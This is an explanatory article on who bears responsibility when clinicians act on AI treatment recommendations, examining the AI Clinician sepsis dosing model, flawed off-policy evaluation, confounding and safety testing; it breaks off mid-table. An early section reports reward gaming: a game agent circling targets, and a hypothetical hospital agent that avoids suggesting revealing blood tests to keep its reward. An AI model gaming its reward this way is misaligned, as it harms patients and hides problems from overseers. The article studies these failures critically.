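# Responsibility for treatment decisions made with AI recommendations: the clinician in the loop and the model behind the advice

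## What a treatment recommendation is and what it means to be responsible for one

A treatment recommendation system is a computer program that reads a patient's record and proposes what to do next, for example how much of a drug to give over the coming hours. The program does not carry out its own proposal. A clinician (a doctor, nurse or other professional) reads it and decides on the treatment, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. Diagnostic AI, by contrast, reports a finding, such as a fracture on an X-ray, which a later scan can usually confirm. It is harder to tell whether a dose was right, because the patient receives one dose and nobody sees how that patient would have done on another.

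A patient in intensive care has septic shock. An infection has set off a reaction that damages the organs, and the patient's blood pressure is dangerously low. Treatment may include antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too low a dose of vasopressor leaves the organs short of blood, while too high a dose can cut off the blood supply to the fingers or the gut. A bedside screen shows a recommended vasopressor dose for the next four hours, well above the one the clinician had in mind. The clinician can accept the recommendation or override it by giving a different treatment.

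If the patient then dies, it is not obvious who is responsible, and clinicians know this. A consultant psychiatrist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* expected to be liable, as the clinician of record, after following bad advice, but also asked about the hospital and the software company. The psychiatrist said Jordanian law did not address the question, which "makes every AI-assisted decision feel like standing on sand." A question that is easier to overlook is whether the clinician's power to refuse the dose relieves anyone else of having to examine the program that proposed it.

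### How a program comes to recommend a dose

Researchers have built programs of this kind for treating sepsis, dosing the blood thinner heparin and taking patients off ventilators, many of them with reinforcement learning (RL). An RL agent is a program that learns which action to take in each situation to collect the most reward over time. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, contrast this with supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. A supervised model can predict that a patient is likely to die, but it does not find the best sequence of treatments, because the effect of a dose given now depends on what the clinicians do afterwards.

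Four terms describe the set-up. The state is the patient's recorded condition: blood pressure, laboratory results, age and so on. The action is the treatment chosen, the reward is a score for the outcome, and the policy is the rule that maps conditions to treatments. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

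Here $t$ numbers the decisions in order, $r_t$ is the reward at decision $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If the only reward is 100 points for survival, received at $t = 10$, it is worth about 90 points at the outset with $\gamma = 0.99$, but only about a tenth of a point with $\gamma = 0.5$. At the lower value, the patient's survival would hardly affect which dose came out best.

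The formula contains nothing medical. A designer sets the program's goal for the patient by choosing the reward, and designers can choose badly without noticing. Riachi and colleagues describe a racing game in which the agent earned points for hitting targets along the track. It learned to circle one spot where the targets kept reappearing, and it never finished the race. They imagine a hospital agent that also orders tests and loses reward when results are bad. It might stop suggesting blood tests that would reveal a worsening infection. The software in such a case works as written, so a search for programming errors would find none.

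Most of the successes of reinforcement learning come from games and simulators, where the agent can learn by trial and error. It takes an action, sometimes a random one, observes the result and corrects its estimates. Medical researchers may not try random vasopressor doses on patients, so they train the agent on old hospital records, which show each patient's condition, the treatment clinicians gave and the outcome. To be useful, the agent has to learn a policy from these records that differs from the one the clinicians followed.

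One problem is gaps in the records. Q-learning is a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. It is guaranteed to find the best policy only if every combination of state and action recurs indefinitely, and hospital records fall far short of this. If clinicians always treated their sickest patients aggressively, the records contain no outcomes for such patients under less aggressive treatment, so the program has to extrapolate. Riachi and colleagues cite work by Fujimoto and others in which the estimates for such unseen combinations were too high.

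The records can also mislead about the cases they do contain. Confounding is a misleading link between treatment and outcome that arises because a third factor affects both. In the best-known medical example, which concerns prediction rather than treatment advice, pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to receive intensive care, so a model trained on their records could learn that asthma lowers the risk of death. With vasopressors, the third factor is severity of illness. Sicker patients get more of the drug and die more often, whether or not the drug helps them.

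A simulation by Oberst and Sontag, described by Riachi and colleagues, shows how far this can go undetected. They built a simplified sepsis simulator and hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning program. The resulting policy scored highly on the usual methods for estimating a policy's value from past records, but did poorly when they ran it in the simulator. For one simulated patient, whose vital signs were normal apart from a dangerously low glucose level, the policy was to stop treatment. The experiment is artificial, and they designed it to exhibit the problem. But they could check the estimate against the truth only because they had the simulator, and a hospital without one would have to find out by using the policy on patients.

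### Responsible in which sense

At least four parties are involved when a patient receives a dose recommended by an AI model. The developer, a company or research group, chooses the data and the reward and supplies the model. A regulator may allow its sale. The hospital installs it, and the clinician gives the drug. Much of the literature discusses which of them is "responsible" without defining the word. *The impact of digital health technologies on moral responsibility* (2024), a review of 34 articles, found that writers often equate moral responsibility with liability or accountability without clear justification. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health* reports the same loose usage, along with a common argument that humans are responsible for adverse consequences because there is always a human in the loop. That argument is hard to dispute,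 but it does not specify which humans are responsible or in what sense, and readers are likely to assume it means the clinician.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish four senses of responsibility, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility is the most general. They count an actor as a cause of an event if its contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the event. Many actors can meet this test at once. If the clinician accepts the recommended dose and it kills the patient, the causes include the clinician's act, the program's output, the developer's choice of reward and the hospital's decision to install the system. If the clinician overrides the recommendation and the substitute dose does the harm, the recommendation is normally not a cause, unless it influenced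 the clinician's choice in some other way.

Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Clinicians must judge whether a treatment suits the patient, developers ought to test what they supply, and hospitals ought to decide whether it fits their wards. Porter and colleagues set conditions for assigning such duties fairly. A duty should be clearly stated and appropriate to its context, the person must be able to perform it with the support available, and it should not conflict with that person's other duties. They give the example of carmakers expecting a driver to take over instantly, which people cannot do. A clinician assigned to catch every faulty dose may be in a similar position, depending on how much time there is and what the screen shows. *What's my role?* (2024) lists duties that are unassigned, duplicated or not communicated among the ways in which role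 responsibility fails. The duty to check a dosing model could easily fail in this way, because the developer can count on the clinician to stop a bad dose while the clinician assumes that somebody tested the model before it reached the ward.

A person is morally responsible for an act if it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. Philosophers usually hold that this requires some knowledge of what one is doing and some control over it. Causing harm is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The person caused the explosion but may not be blameworthy for it.

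*Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an article on criminal law, calls the stage before blame answerability, and this stage matters a good deal for the clinician. If I drive into your parked car, you can demand an explanation before you decide whether to blame me, and I owe you one even if it clears me. A steering failure would ordinarily excuse me, but not if I had neglected to have the car checked. "The system recommended it" likewise explains why the patient got that dose, but whether it is a good explanation depends on what the clinician had reason to believe about the system. The hospital and the developer have to answer as well, and the question for them is closer to whether the driver had the car checked.

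Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, though Porter and colleagues also use the term to include criminal punishment. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, injured patients usually seek compensation by claiming negligence. The patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. A clinician breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable clinician in the circumstances.

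Either liability or blame can exist without the other. A clinician who approves a reckless dose without looking at the patient deserves criticism even if the patient recovers, but if the dose did no harm, there is nothing to compensate. An employer can owe compensation for an employee's negligence, and *What's my role?* notes that this vicarious responsibility does not require any causal contribution from the employer. A hospital may therefore have to pay even if nobody in its management did anything wrong.

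The program can cause an outcome and can be assigned tasks, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot be morally or legally responsible, since it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* likewise argues that a clinician's accountability cannot pass to a tool that lacks the capacity for ethical judgement. Writers mostly agree on this but disagree about how to divide responsibility among the people involved.

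The most common answer is that the clinician is responsible. In interviews for *Bridging perspectives*, most healthcare professionals and most AI experts placed final responsibility for the decision on the professionals, though some of the experts said it may shift back to developers who leave the proper scope of use unclear. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* (Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas, 2026), which is mainly about diagnostic AI in gastroenterology, describes responsibility as spread over professionals, institutions, developers and regulators, but leaves ultimate responsibility with the professionals and the institutions that deploy the system. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* reports that other writers would assign responsibility by how much control each party has. That principle would place more responsibility on developers, who control the data and the reward.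 Porter and colleagues worry that when it is ignored, the clinician may become a liability sink, a person who absorbs the legal blame for a system's failures despite having little control over them, partly because the nearest human operator is often the easiest to sue.

### Two complaints about black boxes

How much a clinician can know about a recommendation depends on the model. People call a model a "black box" when users cannot follow its reasoning, but also when nobody has checked what data went into it, what goal it was built to meet, or where it goes wrong. Using one term for both defects causes confusion, because a model can have one without the other. An opaque model can be well tested, just as a drug can pass good trials before anyone understands its mechanism. Even a rule that any nurse can follow, such as "raise the dose by one step whenever the pressure falls below a set line",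 may be killing people if nobody has tested it.

In *Presenting artificial intelligence, deep learning, and machine learning studies to clinicians*, Olczak, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) use "black box" mostly to mean that an AI model is opaque. A model may combine thousands of features into patterns that mean nothing to a reader. They point out that other medical technology, and even much human analysis, is opaque in the same way. They say developers should hold back a separate set of cases for the final test and could supply a standardized "model facts" label, like the one that comes with a drug. Neither check requires anyone to see inside the model.

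One of their examples of such a check comes from diagnostic AI. Badgeley and colleagues had a model that successfully predicted hip fractures from X-rays. When they adjusted for socioeconomic factors and for features of the care process, such as which scanner took the picture, the model's performance fell to chance. It had apparently been relying on these factors. The adjustment revealed this without anyone having to trace the network's reasoning.

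Explanations, by contrast, can fail to reveal an error. Olczak and colleagues say that coloured maps showing which part of an image drove a result catch some mispredictions but far from all. Riachi and colleagues suggest that a program could support a recommendation of antibiotics by pointing to the white blood cell count. They add that this kind of explanation may not be enough for a newly discovered treatment strategy, because it does not show how the program interprets the feature. Explanations are still useful, especially to the people doing the checking, because they show where to look.

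However, a dosing model is harder to test than a fracture detector. A held-back X-ray can show whether there is a fracture, but a held-back patient record shows only the result of the dose the patient received. A test on old records has to estimate what other doses would have done, with the gaps and confounding already described. Good results on a separate test set are therefore weaker evidence for a treatment policy than for a diagnosis.

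### Two claims about the clinician in the loop

In their section on validating decision support, Riachi and colleagues make two claims about the clinician's position. The first is that decision support tools, because they keep a practitioner in the loop, "do not exempt health practitioners from the responsibility for their decisions." They do not say which kind of responsibility they mean. They could mean the duties of the role or moral responsibility, but a claim about liability would need a legal argument, which they do not give.

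Their second claim is that nobody can treat the model as a black box just because the practitioner may ignore an unreasonable suggestion. They seem to object both to accepting the model without good evidence and to leaving its suggestions unexplained, since the same section questions the evidence that researchers present for learned policies and discusses ways of explaining a suggestion.

They give the practical reason that a model will be hard to trust after even one questionable suggestion, so clinicians may stop using it and lose its benefit. They cite no experiment for this, though it may well be true. It is a rather weak argument for examining models because it depends on how the advice looks to clinicians, and a harmful dose that looks reasonable would not reduce their trust. Olczak and colleagues also raise the case of a clinician who rejects a correct recommendation because its rationale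 is unclear, and the patient comes to harm without it.

There are better reasons for the same conclusion, and they can be tested against cases. The freedom to override a recommendation protects patients only if clinicians can tell an unsafe dose from a safe one under their working conditions. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians both safe and unsafe recommendations. Developers may also be better placed to see some errors. A badly chosen reward or a confounded record affects the advice for a whole class of patients, but a clinician sees those patients one at a time and may never notice a pattern that a developer could find in an afternoon with the data. The history of the best-known sepsis model is relevant here.

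The remaining reason is fairness. If blame requires knowledge and control, a clinician who uses an unexamined model doesn't have enough knowledge, and the developer and the hospital could have supplied it. Excusing the developer and the hospital from examining the model because the clinician makes the final decision would put the burden on the person least able to carry it. Courts, juries and legislators may not see it that way, since legal liability has its own rules.

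## The AI Clinician: a sepsis dosing model and what examination of its evidence showed

In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues, at Imperial College London, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, published the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor for adults with sepsis. Later sepsis models often copy its design. In records from 128 American hospitals, patients died least often when their doses happened to match the model's. But a group that included three of the model's builders had already found that a policy of giving no treatment can produce the same pattern.

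### Building the model

The training data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymized intensive care records from a Boston teaching hospital. Komorowski and colleagues used 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis. For each admission, they extracted 48 variables, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and drugs given, over up to 72 hours around the start of sepsis. They divided this period into 4-hour blocks.

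They then used a clustering algorithm to reduce the variety of patients to a countable set of states. The algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar readings, and each group became a state. Two more states represented death and discharge. The model treated any two patients in the same state as interchangeable.

Each action combined a total volume of fluid with a highest dose of vasopressor for one block. Each treatment had five levels, no treatment and the four quartiles of the doses clinicians had given, so there were 25 possible combinations. The reward was zero until the end of the record, then plus 100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and minus 100 if not. The discount factor was 0.99, so a late death counted almost as heavily as an early one.

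Next they counted how often patients in each state, on each treatment, moved to each other state over the following 4 hours. These counts gave an estimate of $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that a patient in state $s$ who receives treatment $a$ moves to state $s'$. To find the best policy they used policy iteration, which begins with an arbitrary policy $\pi$ and alternates between two steps. The first step computes the value of each state, meaning the return to expect from there on if clinicians follow the policy:

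$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{s'}T(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\,\big[R(s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

Here $R(s')$ is the reward for arriving in state $s'$. The second step assigns each state the treatment with the highest expected return. The program repeats both steps until no change of treatment raises the expected return.

Suppose that in one state, 80% of patients on one dose survived and 70% of patients on another. Ignoring discounting, the first dose is worth 60 points and the second 40, so policy iteration chooses the first, whether the percentages come from thousands of patients or from ten. The 13,666 admissions used for training contain at most 18 blocks each, spread over 18,750 combinations of state and treatment, so the average combination has at most about 13 blocks of data. Komorowski and colleagues dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times and let the model choose only among treatments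 that clinicians had used fairly often. This removes the most extreme extrapolations, but many of the remaining comparisons must still rest on very few patients.

They built 500 models this way, each using a different clustering and a random 80% of the data. They scored each policy on the remaining 20% by weighted importance sampling, a method of off-policy evaluation, and kept the one whose score had the highest lower confidence bound. They then tested that policy on 79,073 admissions from a second database, which covered the 128 hospitals.

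### The results of 2018

The AI Clinician's policy had a median estimated value of 84.5 in the second database, on the scale from minus 100 to plus 100, against 56.9 for the clinicians' actual treatment. The model recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while patients received them 17% of the time. When a clinician's vasopressor dose differed from the recommended one, it was lower in three cases out of four.

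Komorowski and colleagues also estimated which variables mattered most in the choice of doses. The main variables were medically sensible, and the team called the recommendations clinically interpretable. This gives some reassurance that the model did not base doses on irrelevant details, such as the patient's bed number. It does not rule out confounding by severity, because a model with that flaw would also rely on medically sensible signs of severity.

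The AI Clinician's developers did not claim to have shown that the model saves lives, and they asked for clinical trials. They also listed limitations, including that the database records a laboratory result at the time of the blood sample, so the model sometimes had results that the clinicians were still waiting for. Still, they said in the article's abstract that the value of the model's treatments was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". Their evidence was the estimated value and a plot of mortality against the difference in dose.

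### Mortality where the doses match

The plot compared mortality with each patient's average difference between the dose given and the dose recommended. Mortality was lowest near zero difference and rose on both sides, in a U shape. This pattern can easily be read as evidence that following the model would have saved patients whose doses were above or below its recommendations.

To see why this does not follow, suppose a hospital has three groups of patients and treats each group according to how ill its patients are.

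| Patients | Dose given | Deaths | Difference from "give nothing" | Difference from "give everyone 5 units" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 units | 10% | 0 | −5 |
| Moderate | 2 units | 25% | +2 | −3 |
| Severe | 5 units | 50% | +5 | 0 |

Judged by these doses, the rule "give nothing" would look best even if the drug works, because mortality is lowest among the patients whose treatment matched the rule and climbs steadily as the difference grows. If 70% of the severe patients would have died without the drug, the table would be the same, because it contains nothing about patients who went without a drug they needed. Following the rule would then kill another 20 of every 100 severe patients.

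By contrast, the rule "give everyone 5 units" matches what clinicians did only for severe patients, so it looks deadly whatever the drug does. The plot therefore makes any rule look good if it agrees with clinicians about the patients who were going to do well anyway.

The AI Clinician's published percentages suggest that its plot had this problem. If patients received vasopressors 17% of the time and the model recommended them 30% of the time, then at least 53% of the time the patient received none and the model recommended none. Komorowski and colleagues counted the dose as matching 58% of the time, so at least nine in ten matches were of this kind. Patients who are managing without vasopressors would have a low death rate under almost any model.

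Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested this type of plot in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They trained their own model on data from sepsis patients in the Boston database, then drew the plot for that model, for a policy that chose treatments at random, and for one that never treated anybody. All three produced the U shape, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable.

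The dose levels partly explain this. A few patients get very large doses, which stretch the horizontal axis so much that the lower quartiles of dose lie very close to zero. Recommending any level below the top one then looks much like recommending no dose at all, and the curve mostly shows that patients on large doses die more often.

The experiment shows that nobody could have used the plot to tell good doses from bad ones. It tested a closely related model, not the AI Clinician itself, so it does not show that the AI Clinician's own doses were bad. The check was also easy to run, since anyone who can draw the curve for a model can draw it for random treatment.

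### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

The estimated value of 84.5 came from a more principled method. Off-policy evaluation means estimating from past records how patients would have fared under treatment rules that were not used on them. Importance sampling does this by giving each patient a weight. If the clinicians happened to do what the new policy recommends, the patient's outcome counts heavily, and if they did something else, it counts for little or nothing. The weight of patient $i$ is

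$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{clin}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment that the patient received at decision $t$, and the denominator is the probability that clinicians would choose it. Weighted importance sampling then averages the returns $G_i$ of the patients:

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

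A fixed policy always recommends the same treatment in the same state. In the weight given to a patient's record, the numerator for each decision is therefore 1 if the clinician gave that treatment and 0 otherwise. The weight is a product over all the decisions, so a single 0 makes it 0. Suppose clinicians agree with the policy half the time and each record has 10 decisions. The chance that they agree on all 10 is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, so only about 10 of 10,000 patients would count toward the estimate. If one more of those 10 had died, the estimated death rate would rise by about 10 percentage points.

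Komorowski and colleagues knew about this problem and softened the policy for the evaluation, so that it chose the recommended treatment 99% of the time and something else 1% of the time. No patient then has a weight of exactly zero. In the example, however, a patient whose clinicians departed from the policy once would typically count for about a hundredth of a patient whose clinicians never did. The roughly 98 patients with one departure would together count for about as much as one full match. The result therefore still depends mostly on the same few patients.

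Gottesman and colleagues tested their own model on 3,855 patients, of whom an average of 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 blocks against 13 for the whole group, because a shorter stay includes fewer treatment decisions that could differ from the policy's. Even for a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment, the effective number of patients was only 167.

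The choice of estimator changed the ranking of the policies. The learned policy appeared better than the clinicians under one weighted method, which also uses a fitted model of the patients. It showed no clear advantage under another, which uses no such model, and the policy that scored best under that method was never to give fluid or vasopressor. That policy scored best because the only records that match it come from patients who needed no treatment.

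Gottesman and colleagues also checked values by converting them into death rates. In their set-up a value of 50 already meant that nobody died, yet their fitted model of the patients gave an estimate of around 70. For the AI Clinician, a rough conversion that ignores discounting turns a value of $V$ into a death rate of $(100-V)/200$, so the AI Clinician's 84.5 means about 8% and the clinicians' 56.9 about 22%. The real hospital death rate in the second database was 16.4%, and the clinicians' figure is too high mainly because discounting lowers every score. If stays were equally long under both policies, correcting for this would bring the AI Clinician's implied death rate close to zero.

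It is very hard to believe that better doses of fluid and vasopressor could prevent nearly all deaths from sepsis. Komorowski and colleagues themselves noted that every new treatment tried in the previous 10 to 15 years had failed to reduce mortality. The policy may still have been somewhat better than the clinicians', but an estimate this implausible cannot show that it was.

The clustering is another weakness. In a separate test, Gottesman and colleagues divided patients into 100 states, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point. The new policies chose the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time, and with 200 states the agreement fell to 14%. A patient could get a different recommendation because of a random number. These results can't be compared directly with the AI Clinician, which used 750 states and was selected from 500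 candidates, but Komorowski and colleagues also found some sensitivity to the clustering. When they kept the chosen policy fixed and re-estimated the clinicians' behaviour from 500 different clusterings, the model's lower confidence bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound 66.4% of the time.

Choosing the best of 500 candidates also favours lucky ones, since the highest score partly reflects chance. Testing on a second database addressed that problem well but did not address confounding, because sicker patients get more vasopressor and die more often in those hospitals too. Importance weights correct only for differences in the recorded state. If the clinicians acted on something that the 750 states do not capture, the estimate can be wrong however many patients the data include.

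In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), including Komorowski and his co-author Aldo Faisal, turned these difficulties into questions for readers of such studies. Did the model have all the information that clinicians used? How many patients is the estimate actually based on? Will the policy behave as its designers intended on future patients? The group concluded that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice, because when a policy is close to what clinicians already do, more patients in the records were treated as it recommends. The AI Clinician's policy, which puts patients on vasopressors almost twice as often as clinicians did, is a large change from existing practice.

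### A badly chosen reward and a missing variable

Even a perfect evaluation would measure only how well a policy maximizes its reward. The AI Clinician's reward is survival at 90 days, which patients want, but it is known only long after most of the treatment decisions. Many designers therefore add smaller, intermediate rewards, which make learning easier but can change what the policy is trained to achieve.

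Riachi and colleagues describe an earlier sepsis model by Raghu and others, whose reward included the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. The model lost points when a patient's score was high and when it rose. The resulting policy recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis. Raghu and colleagues attributed this to the small number of severe cases in the data. Gottesman and others suggested that the reward also contributed. In the records, the sickest patients had high SOFA scores and nearly always received aggressive treatment, so aggressive treatment often coincided with lost points.

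There is a safe way to add intermediate rewards. A designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the patient's state, such as an estimate of the chance of survival, and adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward at each step. Over a whole stay these terms cancel in pairs. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end, what remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the patient's condition on arrival. No treatment can change it, so the best policy is the same as before. Riachi and colleagues note that Raghu's reward did not have this form. The model therefore had an incentive to optimize something other than survival.

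The reward probably doesn't fully explain this. Gottesman and colleagues saw the same tendency to undertreat the sickest patients in models rewarded only for survival at the end. Aggressively treated patients in very poor condition often died, and the records contained no similar patients who went untreated, so an option that hardly anyone had tried could look better than one with known bad results. The AI Clinician was restricted to common treatments, which helps protect against this problem. On average, it recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave.

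They report a similar distortion in a model that could recommend only when to put patients on a ventilator. It recommended ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did, apparently because it could identify patients who needed extra care but had no other treatment to recommend. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to its choices. The AI Clinician could recommend fluids and vasopressors but not antibiotics or ventilation, so some of its extra vasopressor may have stood in for those missing treatments. Nobody could tell whether it did from the recommended doses alone.

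A missing variable can do more damage than a missing treatment, as the simulation with hidden glucose described earlier shows. In the original article, *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) simulated patients with four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and three possible treatments. Patients went home when all four signs were normal and all treatment had stopped, and died if three signs were abnormal at once. One in five had diabetes, which made their glucose more likely to fluctuate.

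They generated 1,000 patient records using a near-perfect simulated clinician who could see everything but chose at random 5% of the time. They then trained a policy on these records, leaving out glucose and diabetes. Weighted importance sampling, the method used to evaluate the AI Clinician, rated this policy above the simulated clinician, but the policy did poorly in the simulator.

The error came from a real pattern in the records, where patients with normal heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen usually went home once treatment stopped. The simulated clinician stopped treatment when their glucose was also normal, but the learning program had no glucose data. It treated stopping treatment as the cause of discharge, so its policy was to stop treatment even for a patient whose glucose was dangerously low.

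Oberst and Sontag also tried a way to find such errors without a simulator. They estimated what would have happened to each patient under the new policy, then picked out the 10% of records in which the patient had died but would supposedly have lived. Clinicians can check these cases, the model's boldest predictions, against the full chart. In their example, the low glucose was immediately visible in the chart. They acknowledge that different assumptions about chance events can fit the same data equally well and give different answers about an individual patient. The estimates can therefore help clinicians choose which charts to read, but they cannot establish who would have lived.

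### Models and audits in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the AI Clinician's design. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) uses the same grid of 25 treatments and a reward that penalizes high SOFA scores and high levels of lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Evaluation methods have become more elaborate. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes sepsis policies that use a language model and scores them in two ways. Fitted Q evaluation trains a function on the records to predict the return from following a policy. A doubly robust estimate corrects such a prediction with importance weights. The researchers cap the weights so that a few patients cannot dominate the estimate, repeat the analysis without the cap, and restrict the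 policies to treatments that overlap with clinical practice.

These improvements address much of the complaint about thin data. But agreement between the two methods is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because both use the same records and the same estimated probabilities. If clinicians acted on a fact that nobody recorded, the omission would skew both results.

Outside sepsis, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a registry of 129,000 stroke patients to choose drugs that prevent blood clots. Importance sampling was useless because the effective sample was only 0.21% of the data. Fitted Q evaluation indicated a small improvement over the clinicians that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). After the researchers added an intermediate reward, the evidence seemed much stronger (p = 0.0002). They then examined whether the apparent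 gain came from confounding built into the reward, and the title suggests they think it did. A small p-value doesn't protect against confounding, because it measures only how easily chance could produce a result.

Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, looked for a confounder created by end-of-life care. When doctors and families decide that further treatment is futile, the staff stop the vasopressors and keep the patient comfortable. The records then show a very sick patient whose clinicians lowered the dose, with no sign that the goal had changed from treatment to comfort. Ren and Liao call it "toxic mimicry" when a model copies this pattern as if it were treatment.

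They audited two models trained on the Boston data. One was a Decision Transformer, a type of neural network, trained here to imitate clinicians' doses from the patient's condition and earlier doses. The other, their own design, did not use earlier doses as input and gave less weight to treatments that were common in the records. The Decision Transformer did better on the usual measures. It reproduced the clinicians' doses far more closely and scored slightly higher on fitted Q evaluation (65.3 against 63.4).

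For the audit, they set the patients' lactate to each of 15 levels, left everything else unchanged, and compared the recommended doses. Guidelines call for more intensive treatment as lactate rises. Their own model's treatment intensity rose steadily, by about 10% in all. The imitator's fell to about 15% below its starting point at moderate to high lactate and recovered only partly at the highest levels. In a second test, on newer records from the same hospital, the imitator recommended less vasopressor for low blood pressure with a fast heart rate and high lactate than for low blood pressure alone.

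The test is a good one because a wrong direction is easy to recognize and the standard scores had missed it. The explanation is less secure. Ren and Liao inferred the cause without labels showing which patients had moved to comfort care. Their measure of intensity in the lactate test combines fluid and vasopressor, so it does not isolate the vasopressor dose. They also changed lactate without changing the earlier doses, which gave the imitator an odd combination of severe lactate and a less ill patient's treatment history. They report the lactate result from a single training run of each model and acknowledge that the variation between runs needs more work.

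The finding also cannot be applied to the AI Clinician, which did not learn by imitation. Komorowski and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2018 and excluded patients who died within 24 hours of the end of the data and whose vasopressors had been stopped by then, because decisions about such patients no longer aimed at survival. Ren and Liao say they followed the AI Clinician's data preparation. If they applied the same exclusion, either it misses many of these patients or something else contributed to the falling doses.

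A policy can also fail when it is used in a different setting from the one it was trained in. Ren and Liao cite a 2025 study by Nauka and colleagues that found difficulties in applying sepsis models trained in intensive care to emergency care. The design makes such difficulties likely. Patients in an emergency department are at an earlier stage and have fewer measurements, and clinicians there make different choices, so the states and counts learned in intensive care may not fit them.

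*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of sepsis models, notes that they assume no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true." It recommends treating most of their output as hypotheses to test and keeping a clinician in the loop. This last recommendation is sensible, but it relies on the clinician to catch errors that took researchers with thousands of records some effort to find.

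### What a clinician could have noticed

Some of these errors would be visible at the bedside. A clinician who reads the chart sees the low glucose and has good reason to continue treatment. A recommendation of almost no vasopressor for a patient in deep shock would also look wrong, as would a dose that falls while the patient gets worse. Confounding often comes from facts that clinicians know but the records lack, so the clinician may know the very fact about a patient that the model is missing. This is the best argument for having a clinician decide. The arrangement works better if the developer has told clinicians what information the model lacks, since a busy clinician may otherwise assume that the recommendation already reflects the glucose.

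The AI Clinician's most typical recommendation, a somewhat higher dose of vasopressor, is a harder case. The dose was within the range that clinicians use, and practice varies a great deal for this condition, so it would not look alarming. If it is wrong, the clinician will probably not learn that from the result either. Suppose the higher dose raises the death rate from 16% to 20%. Among 50 patients, that means 10 deaths instead of 8, a difference a clinician could easily put down to bad luck. A trial would need roughly 1,400 patients in each group to detect that increase reliably.

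The clinician also cannot tell from the screen that another random starting point might have produced a different dose, that the policy's score may depend mostly on a few dozen patients, or that random treatment can produce the same reassuring plot. Neither long experience in intensive care nor more time at the bedside would reveal these problems, but the people who hold the records and the code can check for all of them.

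## Safety tests and hospital trials of dosing models

A developer or hospital can start by checking whether a dosing model recommends doses that any specialist would call dangerous, and whether it still works on live data from a ward. These checks are easier than measuring the model's effect on patients' health and survival, which requires a trial on patients. Few dosing models have reached that stage. Researchers have run tests of these kinds on the AI Clinician and on later models for vasopressin and insulin.

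### Four dangerous doses

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tested the AI Clinician for four hazards. The group included Komorowski and Faisal, who had helped build the model, and safety engineers from the University of York. They adapted a method from autonomous systems engineering in which engineers list the ways a system could do harm, turn each into a condition a computer can check, and count how often the system meets it. The engineers then change the system and count again.

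The four hazards are doses of fluid or vasopressor that are too low or too high. After clinical experts had refined the definitions over several rounds, the team searched 984,269 decision points in the Boston records for patients at risk. In the table, blood pressure is the average over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

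| Hazard | Decision points with a patient at risk | How often clinicians gave the dangerous dose | The model compared with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 53.7% | Less often |
| Highest dose of vasopressor, with blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% | Less often |
| No fluid, with blood pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | 661 | 53.8% | No significant difference |
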